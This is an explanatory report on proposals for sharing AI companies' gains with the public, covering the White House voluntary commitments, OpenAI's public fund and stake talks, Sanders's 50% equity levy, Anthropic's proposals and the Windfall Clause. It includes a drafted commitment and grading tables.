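In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and help people recognize AI-generated images. The eighth commitment comes closest to sharing gains, because the companies agreed to support training that would help workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". It set no spending amount.

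Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children. They scored each company on all 30 by searching its own publications, giving one point where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised and none where they did not.

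| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting models against theft | 17% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, got the six highest scores. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

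These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models, but a company with excellent security might keep the details secret, and some of the eleven mostly use other firms' models. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no monitoring system. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of compliance and require companies to report on their progress, for instance after six months. A promise to pay money would be easier to check than most of these commitments if it named an amount.

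### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% stake

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed, among other ideas, a Public Wealth Fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main passage. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the initial money should come from.

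OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not specify who would pay, how much or when. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to improve them. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on the proposals. The company has not promised to put any of its own shares or profits into the proposed fund.

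On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea with President Trump and two cabinet members. Google, Meta, Anthropic and others would also give up shares under this plan, but none had indicated that they would take part. AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports that OpenAI's March funding round valued the company at $852 billion, which would make a 5% stake worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American.

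The government had not agreed on who should hold such shares either. *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. Shares in Trump Accounts would belong to individual children, so a later government would find them hard to take back. But adults who lose their jobs would get nothing unless they had children with accounts.

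The government acquired its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies. A deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Income from the government's current shareholdings goes into its general funds. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, finds no rule or program that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

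Little seems to have happened since. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 28, 2026) notes that the White House had released no details as of July. Neither side has announced an agreement.

### Senator Sanders's 50% levy

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a much larger, mandatory stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would require AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares. He argues that developers built AI on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should share in the wealth it generates.

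A company would owe the tax once it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. It would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If it later issued 10 million shares to employees or investors, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more. The public's stake would therefore stay at half, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's percentage can shrink. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

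The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury. Seven commissioners would run it, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The commissioners would vote the shares and appoint company directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

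The payout is much less secure than the levy. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill "would guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives. It estimates that paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate that 5%. Congress could spend it on direct payments, health care, schools or housing, and if it appropriated nothing, residents would receive nothing. Alaska's dividend has the same weakness, as the governor's veto showed in 2016. The bill's findings present Alaska as a model but also list its dividends, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

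Another difficulty is finding the cash for the dividend. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out that the bill does not explain how a fund that can't sell its shares would raise the money. The bill may be less strict than that, since it says that no payout "shall require" a sale, which could leave the commissioners free to choose one. But if they sold shares every year to pay the dividend, the public would gradually lose its half of the companies.

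Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half of the companies, so the $1,000 payment would fall to $500 if their value halved.

Another objection is that ordinary savers could bear part of the levy. It would cover companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and public pension funds and ordinary retirement accounts own many of their shares. A saver could therefore lose part of her pension and get some of it back as a dividend. The bill would also give these companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, and Axios doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish the two. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the levy as unconstitutional.

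Schena describes a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported a 50% transfer. In August the bill had only one sponsor, and BillTrack50 (2026) listed no action on it since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considered it unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

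### Anthropic's proposals and gifts

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for new taxes if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He wrote that a large part of the workforce would then probably need long-term income support. The government could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the tax on capital gains. It could also give everyone an investment account. In the meantime, he suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paying job.

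Amodei does not propose a tax rate. The trigger could also cause long arguments, as the definition of AGI did, because people may lose their jobs years before economists agree that demand for labor has fallen permanently.

Axios reports that Anthropic has also argued for capital accounts that give priority to people whose jobs AI threatens, while most of the other proposals treat all citizens alike. A priority rule would give displaced workers more money, but somebody would have to decide which jobs count, as the Labor Department did for workers displaced by trade. Anthropic is also exploring a "digital dividend", according to The Financial Express. Sanders's bill credits the company with proposing a sovereign wealth fund, but the Anthropic page his office cites is a collection of policy ideas, at least some of which came from outside experts.

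So far Anthropic has committed money mainly to research. Its statement accompanying the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the company is willing to help fund the policies it recommends, and announces $350 million in new investments. Of this, $200 million is for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which Anthropic says will support outside research on which policies spread the gains from AI and help workers adapt. This research could be useful, since economists still disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped. But workers who lose their jobs will not receive money from the fund, except perhaps as participants in a trial.

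Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, according to AI Coachella Valley. The gifts could be very large, because a funding round in May 2026 valued the company at roughly $965 billion. But the founders can choose when to give and to whom, so the money may never reach people who lost work.

### Dividends beyond the United States

Nearly all of these proposals are for Americans, although AI will also replace workers in countries that have no large AI developer to tax. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but focuses mostly on the United States.

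The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, wants to create a fund that would share AI's gains with everyone in the world. It can't tax companies, so it depends on developers or governments to contribute. A global fund would also pay each person much less than a national fund with the same amount of money, since $350 billion a year comes to about $1,000 for each American but only about $43 for each person on Earth.

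### Where each commitment stood in December 2026

The table sorts current commitments by how firm they are. A commitment is "binding" if somebody outside the company can enforce it, "offered" if the giver has announced a definite amount, "proposed" if its supporters have published a plan, and "discussed" if it is known only from reports of talks.

| Commitment | Status | Promisor or payer | Beneficiaries | Base | Trigger | Holder | Enforcer |
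|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Binding | OpenAI | Humanity, through grants | About 26% of OpenAI | None; it already owns them | The Foundation | California's attorney general |
| Anthropic's research fund | Offered | Anthropic | Outside researchers | $200 million | Award of a grant | Anthropic | Nobody until it signs grants |
| Founders' pledges | Offered | Anthropic's seven co-founders | Charitable causes | 80% of their wealth | The founders' choice | The founders | Nobody named |
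| Public Wealth Fund | Proposed | Undecided | US citizens | Undecided | Undecided | A public fund | Undecided |
| Sanders's levy | Proposed | AI companies | People in the US | 50% of shares, then 5% of the fund a year | $200 million in AI sales, then a vote of Congress | A Treasury trust fund | Tax authorities for the levy, nobody for the payout |
| Amodei's basic income | Proposed | US government | Much of the workforce | Taxes on companies or capital gains | A permanent fall in demand for labor | US government | Undecided |
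| Windfall Trust's dividend | Proposed | Undecided | Everyone in the world | AI's gains | Undecided | An international fund | Undecided |
| 5% stake | Discussed | OpenAI, and perhaps other developers | US public | 5% of shares | A deal, probably with an act of Congress | Undecided | Undecided |

### Whether a gift of shares buys favor

Some critics believe OpenAI's offer would mainly benefit OpenAI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. When the offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying a profitable model.

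Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% government stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would then gain by helping the company grow. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warned in The Financial Express that a government with a stake becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" and less on protecting the public. Ok Tedi is a worrying precedent, because BHP received legal protection from Papua New Guinea when it gave away its shares.

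Tech Policy Press has made a similar complaint about OpenAI's policy paper, objecting that it combines a vague promise to share wealth with requests for energy subsidies and less regulation of the equipment that carries power to data centers.

OpenAI describes the stake as a way to give the public a share of AI's gains. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that week that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules." The history of the idea partly supports the company's account. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported in early June that Altman had been promoting public stakes to the administration for a year, so the idea did not come from the dispute over the new models. But a stake would give the government the same financial interest whatever Altman's motives.

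A better defense is that the government already has such an interest, because the federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits. A 5% stake would add to that interest without creating a new kind of conflict. However, developers that are losing money pay little tax, while the value of a stake can fall on the day an agency blocks a model. If every major developer gave up the same percentage, the government would have less reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals, but it would still have a reason to favor the industry over people who lose work.

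Sanders's bill tries to address this conflict by barring commissioners from owning AI stock and letting the fund's directors put safety ahead of profit. But members of Congress would vote on a dividend that rose and fell with AI share prices, and they might press regulators to protect it. Others object to government ownership altogether. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned that the plan would lead toward nationalization.

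Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, would simply tax the companies. A tax also gives the government a reason to want high profits. But Congress can impose a tax without the companies' consent, so the companies could not offer it in exchange for lighter regulation.

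## Drafting and grading an AI windfall commitment

Congress can tax AI developers whether or not they agree, but a developer could also bind itself by contract to share its profits while it still has little to lose. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a contract, which would apply only to profits far larger than any company had earned before. OpenAI helped pay for the research. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the idea deserved more work but were not confident that developers should adopt it.

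### What a developer would owe

The clause compares a developer's yearly pre-tax profits with world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Inflation alone therefore can't trigger a payment. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched four brackets that work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of those profits the developer gives away |
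|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a developer makes a profit equal to 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. The developer owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and about 10% of the developer's profits. Divided equally, that is about $31 for each person on Earth.

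A developer that earned $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion, or about $1 per person worldwide. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had reached 1%. They included the small payments in the 1% bracket so that a developer would get used to paying and find it harder to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

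Competition could shrink the payments drastically. If one developer earned profits equal to 4.5% of world output, it would owe about $851 billion. If five developers earned 0.9% each, their total profit would be the same, but together they would owe $48 billion. The five might put just as many people out of work, but the payments depend on how concentrated the profits are, not on how many people lose their jobs.

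### Why US corporate law would probably allow it

Directors must run a company in its shareholders' interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving profits away. O'Keefe and colleagues studied the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, and they allow donations of a reasonable size. To judge what is reasonable, they use the limit on tax deductions for corporate charity as a guide, which is 10% of a company's income. The developer in the example would give slightly more than that.

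O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would then start to owe $488 billion a year. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise costs it $649 million today, about 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, it may gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

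This argument gets weaker as AI improves. For a company with a 20% chance of owing the same sum in ten years, the promise would cost $340 billion, about 500 times as much. Directors would struggle to defend that as a reasonable donation. Once they have signed, however, the beneficiaries become more secure over time, because shareholders generally have three years to sue and the first large payment does not restart that period.

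### Where the contract could fail

Even if the law allows a developer to pay, a court may be unwilling or unable to force it to. Courts often refuse, for example, to enforce a bare promise of a gift. American courts make exceptions for pledges to charity, though California and New York require that someone has acted on the pledge. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online legal analysis from a project its author shelved in 2023, warns that English courts would not enforce a pure gift promise unless the parties signed it as a deed, a formal document that binds without anything in return.

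Damages are harder to set. If a developer breaks the contract before it earns a windfall, a judge has to estimate what the beneficiaries have lost. Suppose the payments would be worth $1 trillion if the windfall came. A developer's engineers might put the chance at 50%, for an expected loss of $500 billion. A skeptical judge might put it at 1% and award $10 billion, or dismiss the claim as speculation.

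The beneficiaries could ask the court to order the developer to perform the contract, but courts usually prefer to award money and are reluctant to make a company break a later contract with an innocent buyer. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that such orders would be unavailable in many situations, and calls the lack of good remedies the clause's most serious problem. A developer might then choose not to pay. If it owes $250.8 billion, has a 40% chance of losing in court and would spend $1 billion on lawyers, refusing would cost it about $101 billion on average, about $150 billion less than paying.

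The board could also restructure the company, as OpenAI's did when it removed the cap on investors' returns. For example, it could sell its AI business to a company that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the business was worth. But the buyer could pay with its own shares, which the seller would then pass on to its shareholders. Those shareholders would own much the same business without the clause, so a low price would cost them little. To prove bad faith, the beneficiaries might have to show what the AI was worth before it had earned anything.

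Careful drafting can reduce these risks. The organization that will receive the money can promise something in return, such as setting up programs to distribute it, and both sides can sign a deed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and listing forbidden transactions, because English courts have often interpreted duties of good faith narrowly. It also suggests requiring a day's notice before certain transfers of AI technology, so the beneficiaries can ask a court to stop them. A panel of experts could estimate damages in place of a judge, though the developer would want the panel to include skeptics.

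### Giving a trust shares at signing

A stronger fix is for the developer to make part of the payment when it signs, by issuing shares to a trust. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several share-based arrangements, including bonds that turn into shares once profits reach a certain level. If the trust already has the shares, nobody has to prove later that profits reached that level.

Holding shares also helps protect the trust if the developer restructures. If the developer exchanges its AI business for another company's shares and distributes them to its own shareholders, the trust receives its portion. This requires that the trust have the same right to such distributions as other shareholders, and that the developer be unable to change that right without the trust's consent.

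A fixed stake brings in less than the windfall clause when profits are extremely high. Ignoring taxes, a 5% stake is worth more until profits pass about 1.3% of world output. If profits reached 2% of world output, the trust's share would be $120 billion, less than half of what the clause would require. Selling new shares to others also reduces the trust's percentage. If a developer sells a tenth of the enlarged company in each of four funding rounds, a 5% stake falls to 3.3% unless the trust receives extra shares.

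Companies have kept promises like this on a smaller scale. Before listing its shares in 2004, Google said it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and it followed through the next year. But an AI developer may need its shareholders' approval to issue the promised shares, so the commitment is easier to arrange before ownership is widely spread.

### A draft in nine steps

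The draft below combines shares with a yearly cash payment because young technology companies often pay no dividends. Its percentages are examples, and the parties would have to negotiate the actual ones.

| Step | Choice | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Half to people who lose work in listed occupations, in any country; half to the public in equal payments | Some recipients would have lost their jobs anyway | Far more people lose work in those occupations than receive money |
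| Base | 1% of worldwide revenue from AI in any form, including affiliates' revenue | Payments fall due even in loss-making years | Customers report spending more than the developer reports earning |
| Trigger | First payment one year after signing; 2% on revenue above 0.1% of world output | The developer pays before it is rich | The first payment is late |
| Adjustment | A minimum payment that rises with prices, and a stated interest rate on late payments | The minimum is hardest to pay in a bad year | Payments buy less each year while revenue grows |
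| Instrument | A deed, plus 5% of the shares issued at signing, with more whenever the company issues shares to others | Existing owners give up 5% at once | The trust's percentage falls |
| Holder | An independent trust that gradually sells shares and invests elsewhere | It gains less if the shares keep rising | After ten years, most of its money is still in one company |
| Audit | The trust chooses an auditor, who can inspect the developer's books and publishes the results | Fees, and some risk to trade secrets | Late or repeatedly corrected accounts |
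| Enforcement | Trustees, unions and groups of recipients can sue at the developer's expense | Some weak lawsuits | A year passes after a missed payment and nobody sues |
| Amendment | Changes need the consent of the trustees and a vote of recipients | Mistakes take longer to correct | The developer announces a change before recipients have voted |

The list of occupations avoids the main difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, because a translator would not have to prove that AI took her job. Somebody still has to keep the list up to date, and the developer should not control it. The other half of the money goes to the public because many losses, such as those of young people who never get a first job, won't fit any list.

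O'Keefe and colleagues based their proposed commitment on profits, but the Robinson treaty case and the mining agreements show how much room a profit base leaves for deductions. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered using a company's market value, which is hard to push down without angering shareholders. A share of revenue is easier to check than a share of profit, but it can be a larger commitment than its percentage suggests. For a developer that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, 1% of revenue is 5% of profit.

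The draft's trigger is a date because the parties could spend years arguing over "AGI" or "a permanent fall in demand for labor." The higher rate applies above a revenue threshold tied to world output, which the parties can take from the World Bank's published estimate. At an output of $120 trillion, the threshold would be $120 billion. A developer with revenue of $150 billion would then owe 1% of the first $120 billion and 2% of the next $30 billion, or $1.8 billion in all.

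A trust's location matters, as Ok Tedi's savings showed, and so do its assets. A trust that keeps all its shares in the developer could lose most of its value in one bad year for the company. Selling a tenth of its remaining shares each year would leave it with about 35% of the original number after ten years. To keep a government or company from influencing the trust, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing managers from different countries and barring them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries.

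The auditor needs figures that don't come from the developer. Senator Sanders's bill would require companies that buy more than about $25 million of AI products or services to report the purchases to the tax authorities, according to the U.S. Senate summary. A private contract can't impose this requirement on every customer, but it can let the auditor question a sample of large ones.

Usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Manne to let charities give outsiders a contractual right to monitor and sue them. The draft would give outsiders this right over the developer as well as the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving the trust access to any AI that would give the developer an advantage in court.

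### What the shares would pay

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth roughly $42.6 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5% of its value a year, each of about 342 million Americans would get only about $6 a year. The table applies the same 5% payout to larger stakes. Sanders's office expects a 50% stake in the companies his bill covers to be worth $7 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion.

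| Stake | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | $2,050 | $102 |
| 50% of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

The companies would have to be worth about $137 trillion for 5% stakes to pay every American $1,000 a year. Axios reported that industry supporters of a public fund had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, so the $6 figure is based on the largest stake they discussed.

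A small stake could still matter if the money went to fewer people. The yearly payout from 5% of OpenAI is $2.13 billion, which would give one million displaced workers $2,130 each. That could pay for a course or a few weeks' rent, but it wouldn't replace a salary.

### Grading OpenAI's offer and Sanders's bill

The same nine steps can be used to grade a commitment. In the table, "firm" means the terms contain a definite rule that an outsider could check, "partial" means they settle only part of the question, and "missing" means they leave it open. The grades are based on what was public in early December 2026.

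| Step | OpenAI's possible 5% stake | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Partial: the American public, but nobody has settled who would be paid | Partial: people in the US, with nothing reserved for displaced workers |
| Base | Partial: 5% of the shares, with no published terms | Firm: 50% of each class of shares |
| Trigger | Missing: it depends on a deal | Partial: $200 million in AI sales triggers the levy, but only Congress can trigger a payout |
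| Adjustment | Partial: the value follows the share price, but the percentage could shrink | Firm: the public receives a new share for every share issued to others |
| Instrument | Missing: only talks so far | Partial: a statute, if Congress passes it |
| Holder | Missing: undecided | Partial: commissioners whom the president can't freely dismiss, but a fund inside the Treasury |
| Audit | Missing | Firm: the commission publishes its votes every quarter, and large customers report purchases |
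| Enforcement | Missing | Partial: penalties for companies that don't hand over shares, no remedy for unpaid residents |
| Amendment | Missing | Missing: a later Congress could change the terms by an ordinary law |

OpenAI's grades are poor partly because the talks were at an early stage. Axios called them "very preliminary" in July. A month earlier, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake in the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman proposed a fund modeled on Alaska's. Unless the fund's terms differ from Alaska's, lawmakers could cut the dividend as they did there.

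The bill deserves its better grades for collecting shares. Under the U.S. Senate text, for example, a company could not reduce what it owes by buying back its own shares. The payout is still the weak point. If the text itself appropriated the money and specified who should receive it, payments could continue without a new vote each year. A later Congress would have to act to stop them, for example by repealing the rule.

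The bill would also have to let the fund raise cash. If the companies paid no dividends and the commissioners sold 5% of the fund's shares each year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to about 24% in 14 years. A lower payout in the early years would preserve more of the stake.

### Would investors leave?

An investor choosing between two similar developers will prefer the one that gives nothing away. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives. The problem could be serious for AI developers, whose investors may be paying mainly for the small chance of an enormous success. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of being worth $500 billion and a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion. More than half of its $975 billion expected value comes from the unlikely case. Promising to give away 10% of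 the company's value in that case has an expected cost to investors of $50 billion, slightly more than giving away 5% of the shares today.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that new investors could receive shares with a prior claim on the profits. But if those shares were exempt from the promise, the developer could keep selling them and use the money to buy back the shares the promise covers. Binding competitors to the same terms is safer. Altman reportedly wants every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage, which would remove the competitive disadvantage among them, but not against foreign rivals.

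If developers arranged this among themselves, they might break competition law. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely in Britain, but the penalties include fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the agreement would be void. It therefore advises developers not to publicize that they have signed, but they would then lose much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile. A law that binds every developer avoids this problem.

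High rates could also discourage developers from investing in new projects. O'Keefe and colleagues expect little effect on innovation, because windfalls are so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's present value. But the chance of a windfall accounts for more than half the value of the developer in the example above. Once profits reach windfall levels, the rates directly reduce the return on new projects. If a project returns 20% a year before tax, 11.8% is left after the 21% federal corporate tax and a 20% windfall payment that the developer can't deduct. In the 50% bracket, only 5.8% is left, which is less than many investors require. This is a good reason to keep the rates moderate, or to have the developer give away shares at the start, since the percentage owed would not increase with profits.

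### Fixed terms and an unknown future

Another objection is that nobody knows what AI companies will look like in 20 years, so rigid terms could become unfair or useless. If competition cut a developer's profit margin from 20% to 4%, a payment of 1% of revenue would rise from 5% of its profits to 25%. The draft could let the developer pay in new shares, valued at the market price, in any year when it makes a loss or very little profit. The developer would keep its cash, and the beneficiaries would still be paid in full.

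The parties can also schedule a review every ten years that could change the list of occupations or add new kinds of income to the base. If they can't agree, the existing terms continue. For Shingwaukonse's descendants, by contrast, any increase above $4 required a new decision by the Crown.

Governments may later tax the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause but a poorly designed national one should not. They doubt anyone could write this distinction into the contract in advance, so they propose an independent body to decide. So that a new tax doesn't become an excuse not to pay, the developer should keep paying until the body rules and get credit only for tax money that reaches the same beneficiaries.

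### Where the historical comparison weakens

Many of the older promises involved something that could not move, such as a valley, a mine or a river. An AI developer can transfer software and patents to another country in a day and run its models in whichever data centers it chooses. Sanders's bill would still treat some companies that move abroad as American, including many whose former shareholders still own more than half of the stock. Such rules make it harder to leave, but they can't stop a foreign rival from taking a developer's customers.

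Data centers are expensive to move and need local land and electricity, so towns that host them could bargain for a share of the gains, as Norway's hydropower municipalities did. But the people in those towns are usually not the ones losing work to AI.

Public ownership is also less clear for AI. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI also comes from a public resource, humanity's knowledge, but the public holds no legal title to a share of what developers earn from it.

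People who lose their jobs to AI may live far from both the developer and its customers. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with AI, workers in the Philippines lose their jobs while the revenue appears in the United States. Neither an American tax nor a fund for American citizens would reach those workers. The Windfall Trust's proposed global fund could reach them, and its payments would start with the most economically vulnerable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. But the fund's beneficiaries could not easily organize across borders to demand that developers contribute.

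Most of these workers also have little to withhold. Coal miners and longshoremen could stop work until employers agreed to pay, and musicians could refuse to make records. A translator can't stop a developer from selling a model that has already learned from millions of translations. The developers' own engineers have more bargaining power, and so do governments that approve data centers or buy AI services, but they would have to use it on behalf of the displaced workers.

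A developer that owed a large windfall payment would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its own AI to find loopholes. An offer made for political protection can also disappear when the danger passes. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had earned huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, feared criticism and nationalization, so it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits.
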